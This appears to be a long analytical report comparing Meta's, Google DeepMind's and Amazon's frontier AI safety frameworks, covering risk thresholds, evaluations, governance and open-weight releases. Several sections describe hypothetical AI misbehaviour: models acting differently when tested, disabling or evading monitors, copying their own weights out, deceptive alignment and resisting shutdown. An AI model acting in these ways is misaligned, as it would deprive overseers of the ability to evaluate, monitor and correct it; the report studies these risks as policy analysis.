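By his own figure, a majority may not be enough. If a self-improving system has a share *s* of the world's computing power and uses it *k* times as efficiently as everyone else, it outweighs them all when *ks* is greater than 1 − *s*, or when *s* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). For *k* = 100, that threshold is just under 1 per cent, so people could direct 98 per cent of the world's computing power and still be outweighed. The balance would hold only if the improvements reached everyone's agents quickly or several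 labs achieved self-improvement at about the same time. Zuckerberg mentions the second possibility, but admits that nobody can count on such systems being benevolent.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta's open releases began partly by accident. VentureBeat reports that Meta offered the first Llama only to researchers, in February 2023, and that the weights leaked on the message board 4chan in early March. Llama 2, released that July, came with a licence that let most businesses run it themselves. By early 2026 people had downloaded Llama models 1.2 billion times. But Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Zuckerberg rebuilt Meta's AI operations that summer under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI.

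In his July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible, but wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to retreat from open source. Zuckerberg had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop opening its models if a change in their abilities made openness irresponsible, but by the time of the letter he had come to think superintelligence was close.

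Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the rebuilt group, on 8 April 2026 but did not release its weights. The model was available in Meta's app and website, and selected customers could try it through a programming interface. Wang said Meta planned to open later versions. Meta did so in August, when it released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, on the day of Zuckerberg's letter. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that he also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta released that version on 15 October, and its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters.

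According to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for use outside its own services, but it offers its stronger Muse Wonder models only through a programming interface. Outsiders can use Wonder, so Meta isn't keeping its best models to itself in quite the way Zuckerberg warned against. But they can't inspect its weights, and Meta can cut off their access. Both of Zuckerberg's 2024 arguments apply far better to Glimmer and Spark Open than to Wonder.

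### Which risks count

Meta's rules have also changed. Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, and this report discusses version 1.1. The latest version found, version 2, is renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and is dated 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark came out. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls version 2 significantly more rigorous and says it applies to open and closed models alike. In 2025 Meta wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly. Version 2 still praises openness but no longer states that intention.

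Meta covers a risk only if it passes four tests. It must be plausible, meaning that Meta can trace a path to the disaster and simulate at least one scenario along it. It must be catastrophic, with large, devastating and possibly irreversible effects. It must be "net new", meaning that people couldn't already cause the same disaster at that scale or cost. And it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that the damage is immediate or nobody can feasibly repair it.

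These tests keep the list short, but they can exclude serious dangers. Suppose a power company slowly comes to rely on AI until its engineers no longer know how to run the grid themselves. Each step might look reversible, and no single moment would be catastrophic. Meta says it deals with gradual harms through other safety processes. It lists the gradual loss of human oversight as something to investigate but sets no threshold for it.

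Meta's "net new" test for deciding which disasters count has improved. In 2025 Meta compared a disaster with what people could do using "existing tools and resources", which could include other companies' AI models. Version 2 excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison, so a dangerous model on the market no longer makes the next one look harmless. This avoids the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum described. However, both versions define an uplift study, an experiment on how much a model helps people with a task, as a comparison with people who can use existing AI models. Meta can therefore still measure a model's contribution against a baseline that changes as existing models improve.

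### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

Meta describes ways the disasters on its list could happen, which it calls "threat scenarios", and rates a model by how much it could help bring one about. Both versions of its written rules have three ratings.

| Rating | Test in 2025 | Heading in 2025 | Test in 2026 | Heading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Develop with mitigations |
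| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (in 2026, "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant uplift | Release | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy |

The old "stop" for critical models was never permanent, although the new heading sounds like a retreat from it. Under the 2025 rules, Meta would pause work on a critical model, try to reduce the risk, and check whether other obstacles could still keep the scenario from ending in disaster. If it found any, it could add them to its scenarios and rate the model again. Otherwise, it would not develop the model further until it had identified adequate safeguards. The restriction under the old heading for high-risk models wasn't permanent either,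 since Meta could release one after reducing the risk to moderate.

The 2026 text keeps the central condition. Meta says it will continue developing a critical model only if it has put safeguards in place and validated that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. As written, this is stricter than requiring Meta only to identify adequate safeguards. Regardless of the heading, Meta has to stop development if it can't produce safeguards that meet this standard.

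But Meta has made its promise to halt development more open to dispute. The 2026 table allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase Meta doesn't define, while the text below it requires them to be moderate or lower. Meta also removed the explicit pause for an investigation, and it replaced the rule limiting access to a critical model to a small number of experts with "heightened access controls". METR credited Meta with conditions for halting development while the earlier, plainer wording was still in force.

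The test for a critical rating, however, became stricter. In 2025 a model could be critical only if the scenario would not happen without "this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would be rated critical, because an attacker could use the other one. Meta has dropped that requirement. A model can now be critical if developing it further could be a material factor in a scenario, even if it isn't the deciding one. For high-risk models, the change is smaller than Meta's change log suggests. Meta presents "substantially contribute" as a replacement for "uniquely enable", but in 2025 a high rating needed only significant uplift.

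In both versions, Meta can also avoid the release part of the critical test by changing its plans, because that part depends on whether Meta can mitigate the risk in the *proposed* deployment. If a model is too dangerous to release openly, Meta can propose to host it instead, with filters and monitoring, and rate it again. This is a reasonable way to decide which models to keep closed, but it means a danger Meta can't mitigate in one form of release need not stop the project.

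### How Meta tests for misuse

Meta gives more numbers than Microsoft. For hacking, it starts with simple exercises in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. If the model scores at least 75 per cent in any category with ten tries at each exercise, Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back that deployment until it has finished harder tests. If the tries are independent and the exercises equally difficult, a model that succeeds on only 13 per cent of single tries would reach 75 per cent, so the test is sensitive, which suits a first screening.

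Meta's example for biological weapons is less reassuring. It would want a model to answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on BioTIER, a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40 per cent when testers use typical tricks to get round its refusals. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to up to 60 per cent of those attacks and still meet the second threshold. Meta says it may demand more where the model or its release is riskier, and that a high-risk model needs strong evidence that its safeguards resist attack.

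Meta accepts that refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model. It promises that before it releases a model's weights, it will train a version in the dangerous subjects to see how capable the model could become, and will consider attackers who retrain the model themselves. If Meta does this properly, an open model will have to be safe largely because it lacks the dangerous ability. That standard is much harder to meet than good refusals, and Zuckerberg's argument for openness depends on meeting it.

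### The two loss-of-control outcomes

Meta's written rules did not cover loss of control in 2025. They now do, but count only cases in which people have no feasible way to regain control of a system that could have significant effects in the world. Meta assesses whether people have lost the means of preventing a disaster, rather than trying to predict the disaster itself, and sets thresholds for two such losses.

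One risk is that Meta can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment. This could happen if AI research sped up so much that new abilities appeared faster than Meta could test for them, or if models behaved well in tests and differently afterwards. The other risk is that Meta can no longer monitor a model while it is running. A model might disable its monitors, or learn what they detect and behave accordingly.

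Meta tests for these in two stages. A model goes on to the second stage if it can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, change its test results when asked to, or carry out a side task alongside a conflicting main task. Meta then looks for more worrying skills, such as doing the research of one of its senior engineers or getting past a monitor unnoticed. It also measures how inclined the model is to misbehave. Its examples of acceptable results are at least 40 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50 per cent on a test of misalignment in AI agents. These are lenient thresholds for a model already shown to do hours of work alone, though Meta calls them provisional and says it will weigh other evidence too.

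This is still more than Microsoft has set for loss of control. Meta's version has a gap on containment, because Meta treats a model copying its own weights out of the company, or acquiring money and computing power for itself, only as a subject for further research. Suleyman's doctrine is supposed to prevent these failures, among others.

### Who approves a release

In 2025, an unnamed "leadership team" was responsible for deployment decisions. Version 2 gives that responsibility to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer. In one passage, either official can approve a deployment, but in another, the director carries out the process and the Chief AI Officer must approve.

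Responsibility is clearer, but Wang, the Chief AI Officer, also runs the group that builds the models. He can therefore decide whether a model is safe to deploy while also being responsible for producing a strong one on time. Staff may report breaches anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation, but all reports eventually go to Wang and the director as well as the internal governance staff.

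Zuckerberg addressed part of this problem in an August letter. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed, and that Meta was giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. That would take some power from Wang but less from Zuckerberg, who can replace the directors because he controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes. He didn't say in the letter whether the board could block a release that failed its review.

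The board's powers may already appear in newer rules. Mint reports that Muse Spark Open met release criteria derived from the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta may have replaced version 2 with this framework or only renamed it. If Meta replaced version 2, the promises about critical models may have changed again.

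## Google DeepMind's capability thresholds and safety cases

Like Suleyman, Google DeepMind thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, but it hasn't concluded that developers should settle for a more limited kind of AI. It intends to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), test its models for dangerous abilities along the way, and strengthen its safeguards as those abilities appear. In autumn 2026 Google gave its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group before the general public. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing abilities at this level safely requires a gradual approach, according to El Colombiano's *¿Miedo por la IA?*.

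### Why Google DeepMind expects testing to work

Google DeepMind explains its reasoning most fully in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper concentrates on severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Shah and colleagues argue that nobody can wait for accidents on this scale, so developers must prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence that a dangerous ability exists. The paper calls this the evidence dilemma. This approach differs from the usual engineering practice of learning from accidents, which is how LeCun expected AI to improve.

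Google DeepMind makes four assumptions about how AI will develop. First, nothing in current methods limits AI to human ability, so people will eventually need AI's help to supervise AI. Second, powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, so developers need safeguards they can quickly add to today's training methods. Third, AI may speed up AI research until there is little time to react. Fourth, general ability will grow without large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

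The plan depends most on that last assumption, which the authors call continuity. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the one before, tests can catch a dangerous ability while it is still weak. The authors accept that a single leap from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete would very likely bring a major problem they had not foreseen. They don't assume progress will be slow. Five years' worth could happen in one year and still be continuous in their sense, but developers would have to test far more often.

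A skill can still appear suddenly while general ability grows smoothly. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 80 per cent of the time, it will finish the task on about 11 per cent of its attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it will finish on about 60 per cent. Testers would expect the jump if they scored each step separately, but might not if they only counted finished tasks.

Shah and colleagues cover misuse and misalignment. They leave out honest mistakes by AI systems because they think ordinary safety engineering can mostly handle them. They also leave out structural risks, which arise from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, because solving these often takes new norms or institutions. They warn that competition could push developers into a race to the bottom on safety, a structural risk that matters a great deal to their own plan, and they hope for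 shared standards to prevent it.

They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers should first try to train a model that doesn't pursue harmful aims. In case that fails, they should also limit the model's access and monitor what it does, as they would with an untrusted employee. The second defence is close to what Suleyman calls containment, but he would put containment before alignment.

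### How a model gets from testing to release

Google applies this reasoning in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. In a hypothetical example, Google has just trained a new model called Heron. Its scores are invented because the framework doesn't give any thresholds as test scores.

Heron counts as a frontier model if its general abilities are close to or exceed those of Google's other models. Google must then assess it before releasing it outside the company, using a set of critical capability levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets each level by tracing the main ways a disaster could happen and working out the minimum abilities a model would need for them.

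The assessment relies mainly on early-warning evaluations. Testers might give Heron 100 harmless tasks that stand in for parts of a biological attack. They also try to give it the tools and extra computing power that someone might later add. Suppose Google thinks a model at the critical level would solve about 70 tasks. It sets an alert threshold a little lower, say 60, to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next assessment.

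The ten-point gap gives enough warning only if models improve slowly enough between assessments. If they typically gain 6 points each time, a model that scores 59 today will score about 65 at the next assessment and trigger the alert before reaching the critical level. If AI-assisted research triples that pace, the model could score 77 instead, passing the critical level without an earlier alert. Google says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes the gap too small.

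Heron scores 63, so Google has to assess how close the system is to the critical level, with outside experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan. If Google judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, it may move the alert threshold. Doing this once is sensible, but each move towards the critical level leaves a smaller margin between the two.

After further tests, Google's experts conclude that Heron has reached the critical level for biological weapons. If they had found that it could contribute only to "significant but not severe" harm, Heron would have reached a tracked capability level instead. Google added these lower thresholds in version 3.1 and handles them through a similar but lighter process.

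Google now adds safeguards. It can train Heron to refuse dangerous requests, monitor conversations, verify users' identities, close accounts and pay outsiders to report weaknesses. It also protects the weights more strongly, because a thief could remove the refusals from a stolen copy.

The next step is a residual risk assessment, which estimates the danger that remains with the safeguards in place. Google's testers attack the protected model. Shah and colleagues note that a real attacker may try much harder than a company's testers, so they propose giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. Google may also consider how widely it plans to release Heron, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and how well rivals protect models with the same abilities.

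Because Heron has reached a critical level, Google must add a safety case. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds. For a weaker model, Google can argue inability, using test results to show that the model couldn't do the harm. For Heron, it has to argue that the safeguards will hold, which is harder. Suppose expert testers needed 40 hours to get one dangerous answer out of it. That would show how difficult the safeguards are to beat, but not how many people would spend 40 hours trying or what they would then manage to do. Shah and colleagues admit that turning such results into an estimate of overall risk needs more research. Google has no established figures to rely on for this part of the argument, unlike a structural engineer, who can look up the strength of a steel beam.

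Finally, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, Google can release Heron. It then watches for incidents and may revise the safety case in response.

### The levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research

Rijo (2026) counts five critical levels and two tracked ones in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

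| Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, tracked | Help people with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that do significant but not severe harm | None given |
| Weapons, critical | Help the same people enough to add to the expected harm at a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber, critical | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add to the expected harm at a severe scale | 2+ |
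| Manipulation, critical (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with the same result | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | None given |
| AI research acceleration, critical | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
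| AI research automation, critical | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI abilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

The numbered security levels come from RAND, a research organisation, and higher levels protect against stronger attackers. Level 2+ is Google's own addition, which extends RAND's level 2 to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It may include background checks, dedicated teams to watch for insider threats and a response team on call around the clock. At level 3, Google might also prevent any one person from accessing the model weights on their own, and at level 4 it might isolate the weights further.

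Google decided against a higher security level partly because it thinks the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. This overlooks the possibility that a more capable group could steal the weights and publish them, although level 2+ should make such a theft harder. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that states with ample resources might want the model. But it argues that stronger security would hamper innovation and is probably unwarranted, given automated defences and society's ability to adapt.

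None of these definitions puts a number on "severe". In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, complains that Google doesn't explain how significant harm from weapons differs from severe harm. Whether Heron needs a safety case depends on that distinction. Google is more precise about the baseline, which is a world without generative AI. Heron can therefore reach a critical level even if a rival's model is already dangerous, though Google can count the rival's model in Heron's favour later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

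The level for accelerating AI research is odd in a scheme designed to give early warning, because a model reaches it only after progress has sped up. Google may judge this from its own rate of progress as well as from tests. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to try harder than Google to speed up AI research, so its own experience should show what the model can do. The automation level is forward-looking, but the phrase "any team" in its definition could mean a single team or every team. This level comes earlier than Microsoft's critical level for autonomy, which requires a model to automate AI research at a fraction of the human cost.

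### Stealth and situational awareness

Google defines situational awareness as a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting where it is running, and stealth as its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the tracked level when it has enough of both that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control if no extra safeguards were added. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the level. But the GovAI researcher calls the definition "notably vague" and says it isn't clear which tests would show whether a model has reached it.

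Google DeepMind has described this danger in several ways. Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* had a section on deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. Version 3.0 (2025) described two levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model at level 1 had almost exactly the abilities that now define the tracked level. A model at level 2 might undermine human control even while people monitored its outputs, including its written reasoning. Google called both levels illustrative and set no rules for what risk it would accept at either. It suggested automated monitoring for level 1 and was still researching how to handle level 2.

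Version 3.1 adds some consequences for a model that reaches the tracked level. Google will periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including when its own staff use the model for high-risk work. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. This goes further than Microsoft, which has no threshold for loss of control.

But Google also dropped level 2, so no level now marks the point at which monitoring stops working. Google relies on the two AI research levels to cover the more serious cases. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that a model able to speed up AI research is likely to become part of AI development, where its undirected actions could do a lot of damage. However, a model might learn to hide from its monitors before it could automate a research team. That model would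 be at a tracked level, for which Google requires no safety case.

Google can also accept a model at the tracked level without further safeguards if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. But people learn about a model's propensities largely by testing it, and a model with enough situational awareness may realise it is being tested. Google could look at how the model behaves in ordinary use instead, but a stealthy model might mislead it there too. This problem is no longer distant. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the AI blogger thezvi, Google said in October 2026 that it couldn't rule out an unprotected Argon approaching the tracked level.

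### Where Google leaves itself discretion

Google requires safeguards against misuse only when it deploys a model outside the company. Its staff could use Heron without the refusals or monitoring described above, and its researchers could keep training it. Google thinks background checks and access limits already deal with the risk that an employee misuses a model. The exemption has practical uses. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Kavukcuoglu said Google's internal teams and trusted outside defenders would get Argon without its cyber guardrails so that they could use all its defensive skill. But with this exemption, much of the protection against misuse inside Google depends on vetting people well and limiting access to those who need the model.

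For models at the AI research levels and the stealth level, Google must also find the remaining risk acceptable before "high-risk" internal use, such as automating AI research or building the company's own security systems. Microsoft has no separate rule of this kind.

Even then, Google doesn't require these safeguards before training a model further, only adequate protection of the weights. Based on version 3.0, METR credited Google DeepMind with conditions for halting development, but in that version and in 3.1, the condition for a model at a critical level is about security. Anthropic's original policy went further and required a pause in training whenever safeguards fell behind. Microsoft also promises to pause over any risk it can't sufficiently mitigate.

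Google can relax the security condition too. It may accept less than the recommended level if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches what other companies give similar models. It may also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, which would remove the need to secure them.

It adds that its security recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field adopts them. This is partly right. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each model has an independent 20 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one is stolen is about 67 per cent. If Google alone cuts its own risk to 2 per cent, the overall chance falls only to about 60 per cent. If all five do so, it falls to about 10 per cent. But if only Google has such a model, its own security cuts the overall chance from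 20 per cent to 2 per cent. The argument is weakest when Google is ahead, which is also when a theft would do the most to spread the dangerous ability.

Google also doesn't name the people who decide. The governance section of version 3.1 is one short paragraph, in which Google says it has clearly allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating concerns. As the GovAI researcher points out, it doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Meta's rules at least name the two posts responsible, though one is held by the person who runs model development.

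In August 2026, Google was moving 90 people who assess its models' risks, including weapons risks, from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs, its lobbying and public policy division, according to the iXBT report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), which cites Quartz. Several of them worried about losing their independence and their access to the developers. Helen King, who leads the team, said that its work wouldn't change and that it would keep its access. Leaving the laboratory could make the assessors more independent of the people building the models, though a lobbying division has its own interest in favorable assessments. Because Google doesn't name its governance function, outsiders can't tell whether the move changed who approves a release.

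Google admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective and says it must balance safety with innovation. Judgement is hard to avoid when the tests are this new. thezvi thinks overall judgements work in a company with a strong safety culture but fail completely in one that only wants to look safe. He finds the leading labs' decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything.

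### What changed between versions 1.0 and 3.1

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, added deceptive alignment. It also added a section on governance and accountability, according to its contents list.

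Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, added manipulation and extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models at the AI research levels. Flynn and colleagues said they had also sharpened the definitions of the critical levels to identify the threats that most needed strict governance. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) led with the danger that a model might stop people from switching it off. Version 3.0 listed a greater ability to undermine human control as one possible danger of models that speed up AI research, but it defined only two levels by that ability, and Google called both illustrative. It also had no separate governance section, which version 3.1 added as a short paragraph.

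Version 3.1 is stricter in several ways. Besides adding the tracked levels, Google raised the recommended security for weapons, cyber and manipulation from level 2 to level 2+. It changed "large scale" internal use to "high-risk" internal use, so the rule now covers dangerous use by a small team. It also deleted the words "for example", which in version 3.0 had introduced its conditions for accepting a model at a critical level and left room for others.

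Some of the other changes give Google more discretion. Under version 3.0, it would reassess a later version of a model if the model's abilities had materially improved. Now it does so only if it also believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It may also skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. Google has also removed the word "reliably" from its statement that its process would "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risks. The change log doesn't list any of these changes separately, though it mentions more detail on risk management.

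Version 3.1 of the framework was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in late September 2026, according to Rijo. Google DeepMind applied the framework's critical and tracked levels again in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), and no later version of the framework appears to have come out.

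## Amazon's few public statements and its short framework

In July 2023, Amazon was one of seven companies that promised the White House they would test their models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also published an outline of its safety policies for the Bletchley summit and signed the Seoul commitments. But it appears to have published nothing like Suleyman's essay, Zuckerberg's letters or Google DeepMind's long paper on AGI safety.

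### What Amazon's leaders have said and signed

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders in April 2024 that generative AI might be the largest technological change since the cloud, and perhaps since the internet. In that letter he discussed safety as a product feature called Guardrails, which lets Bedrock customers limit the questions their applications will answer. He was blunter about jobs in June 2025, when he told employees he expected AI to shrink Amazon's corporate workforce over the next few years.

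Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chair, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in December 2023 that powerful AI tools were more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Someone could believe that and still want strict rules in case it is wrong.

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, both signed it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, did not, but this is weak evidence of his views, since people avoid joint statements for many reasons.

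The strongest warning from anyone now senior at Amazon came from Pieter Abbeel before he joined the company. He has led its Frontier Model Research team since December 2025, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a May 2024 article in Science that he co-wrote with researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, warns that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. It asks companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Abbeel was writing as a Berkeley professor, so the article shows his opinion and not Amazon's, but it does show that the person who now builds Amazon's largest models has thought about these risks.

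Amazon's own documents are mostly about security and procedure. Its outline for the Bletchley summit covered security measures, documentation and vulnerability reporting, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *AI Safety Summit*. Two years later, Amazon answered a G7 questionnaire in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It referred readers to the thresholds in its safety framework for its definition of "unreasonable risks", and to the framework's appendix for details of how it protects its models' weights. Amazon's position on severe risk therefore depends largely on that framework.

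### Three thresholds

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, in time for the summit in France. The company promised to revisit the document at least once a year but does not appear to have published a later version. The framework is eight pages long, and the last three are an appendix on Amazon's ordinary security practices.

Amazon sets one critical capability threshold in each of three areas.

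| Area | What a model at the threshold can do |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Give a non-expert interactive, expert-level instruction that would enable them to reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
| Offensive cyber operations | Help a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
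| Automated AI research | Take the place of human researchers and fully automate the work of researching, building and deploying frontier models that would themselves pose severe risks |

These are high thresholds. Suppose a model raised a novice's chance of making a working weapon from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. Success would be fifty times as likely, but the novice would still fail 19 times out of 20, so success would hardly be reliable. The weapons threshold also leaves out experts. Microsoft rates a model high if it gives an expert meaningful help with a new weapon, and METR quotes a similar scenario from Meta's 2025 rules. Under Amazon's definition, a model could help a trained virologist design a new pathogen and stay below the threshold if it didn't help amateurs.

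The cyber threshold has a similar gap. It requires help with new vulnerabilities, so a model that only automated attacks on known flaws would not reach it, even though many organisations are slow to patch those flaws.

The problem with Amazon's threshold for AI research is the word "fully". If a model did 90 per cent of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about ten times as fast, but the model would still be below the threshold because people would be doing some of the work. Google DeepMind has a separate critical level for a model that substantially accelerates AI progress, which would probably cover this case.

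Amazon also explains the danger of automated research differently from Google. It worries that automation could speed up the development of models that pose greater weapons, cyber "or other severe risks". Loss of control could fall under that last phrase, but Amazon doesn't mention it. Google also worries about the risk from the automated researcher itself.

For weapons and hacking, Amazon counts only the help a model adds beyond "other publicly available research or tools". It gives internet search as an example, but the wording could also cover other AI models. This is a measure of marginal risk, and its baseline changes as new tools become public. In December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Anyone can download Ergo, so Amazon could include it in the baseline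 when it assesses its next model.

### From testing to a launch decision

Amazon doesn't define "frontier model" in the framework, by computing power or otherwise, so it decides which of its models the rules cover. It tests those models during training, before deployment, and again before any major update that could meaningfully improve their abilities.

Testing starts with a "maximal capability evaluation", which aims to find the most a model can do in the three areas. Amazon uses automated benchmarks, attacks by expert testers and uplift studies. It accepts that one test usually won't be enough to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, but it doesn't specify what scores would be. It also has no equivalent of Google's alert threshold.

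If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and runs a second evaluation to see whether they work. The safeguards include removing dangerous material from training data, training the model to behave as intended, and filtering what users ask and what the model answers. Amazon also says it trains its models to resist attempts by customers to undo their safety training through fine-tuning. It promises stronger protection for the weights, so that a thief can't copy them and remove the safeguards. If the risk is still too high, for instance because attackers can still reliably get at the dangerous ability, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has found safeguards that reduce the risk enough.

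The testing team must report any model that exceeds a threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon's "senior leadership" then reviews and approves the planned safeguards and makes a go/no-go decision. Amazon doesn't specify in the framework which leaders have to agree. According to eWeek, Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president, has overseen foundation-model development since December 2025. DeSantis also runs Amazon's chip business and introduced Ergo to customers. As at Meta, the executive who is told that a model is dangerous is also responsible for releasing it. Amazon gives its board no role in the process and gives no outsider a veto.

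In its G7 report, Amazon names METR as an outside assessor of Nova Premier's ability to automate AI research and Nemesys Insights as an outside assessor of the weapons risk. The company also promises to publish information about its safety evaluation when it launches each frontier model. This is one of the framework's easier promises to check, though Amazon decides how much to disclose.

### What the framework leaves out

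Amazon's framework uses the word "alignment" several times but sets no threshold or test for misalignment. Amazon describes alignment training as teaching a model to meet the company's standards for safety, security and other qualities. The company doesn't address whether a model might deceive its testers, resist being switched off or pursue aims of its own. It defines critical capabilities as ones that could cause significant harm to the public "if misused", so a model that caused such harm without a malicious user would not fit the definition.

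Amazon never promises to halt development. When METR compared twelve companies, only Amazon, xAI, Naver and Cohere had made no such promise. METR says the promise matters because continuing to train a dangerous model is hazardous if the developer can't protect the weights from theft, and because some problems, such as a model that hides its aims, may only be detectable and fixable during training. Amazon partly addresses theft by promising to add security measures once it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't promise to stop training while it adds them.

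Amazon's promise not to deploy mainly covers public release. The company has no separate rule for its own staff's use of a model, so a system that could automate AI research might do so inside Amazon before any decision on whether to deploy it.

The framework also covers only models that Amazon develops, which leaves out Claude and the other outside models on Bedrock. Some of these are specialised for the areas of risk the framework describes. For example, Amazon's cyber threshold doesn't apply to GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's cybersecurity model. OpenAI's Sam Altman announced at Amazon's re:Invent conference in December 2026 that eligible Bedrock customers could use the model, as MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports.

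Amazon calls Ergo a frontier model, so the framework should apply, but Amazon wrote the safeguards with hosted models in mind. Amazon can't apply its filters to a downloaded copy, and securing weights is pointless once the company has published them. Bezos has invited people to "fine-tune it, modify it", Herrera (2026) reported in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*. Ergo's licence allows this subject to an acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard, but a policy won't stop someone who intends to break it. Amazon's promise to train models that resist malicious fine-tuning is therefore the most important safeguard for Ergo, but it is hard to keep when people have the weights and plenty of time. Amazon's framework doesn't discuss open-weight releases, whereas Meta sets out how it will test a model before publishing its weights.

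### Why Amazon keeps a low profile

One possible explanation is that Amazon's models haven't been good enough to worry about. Krishna led the company's assessment of Nova Premier and judged the model safe for public release (*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model*, 2025). In July 2026 eWeek reported that Amazon was scaling back several Nova models, including Premier, after job cuts in its AGI organisation.

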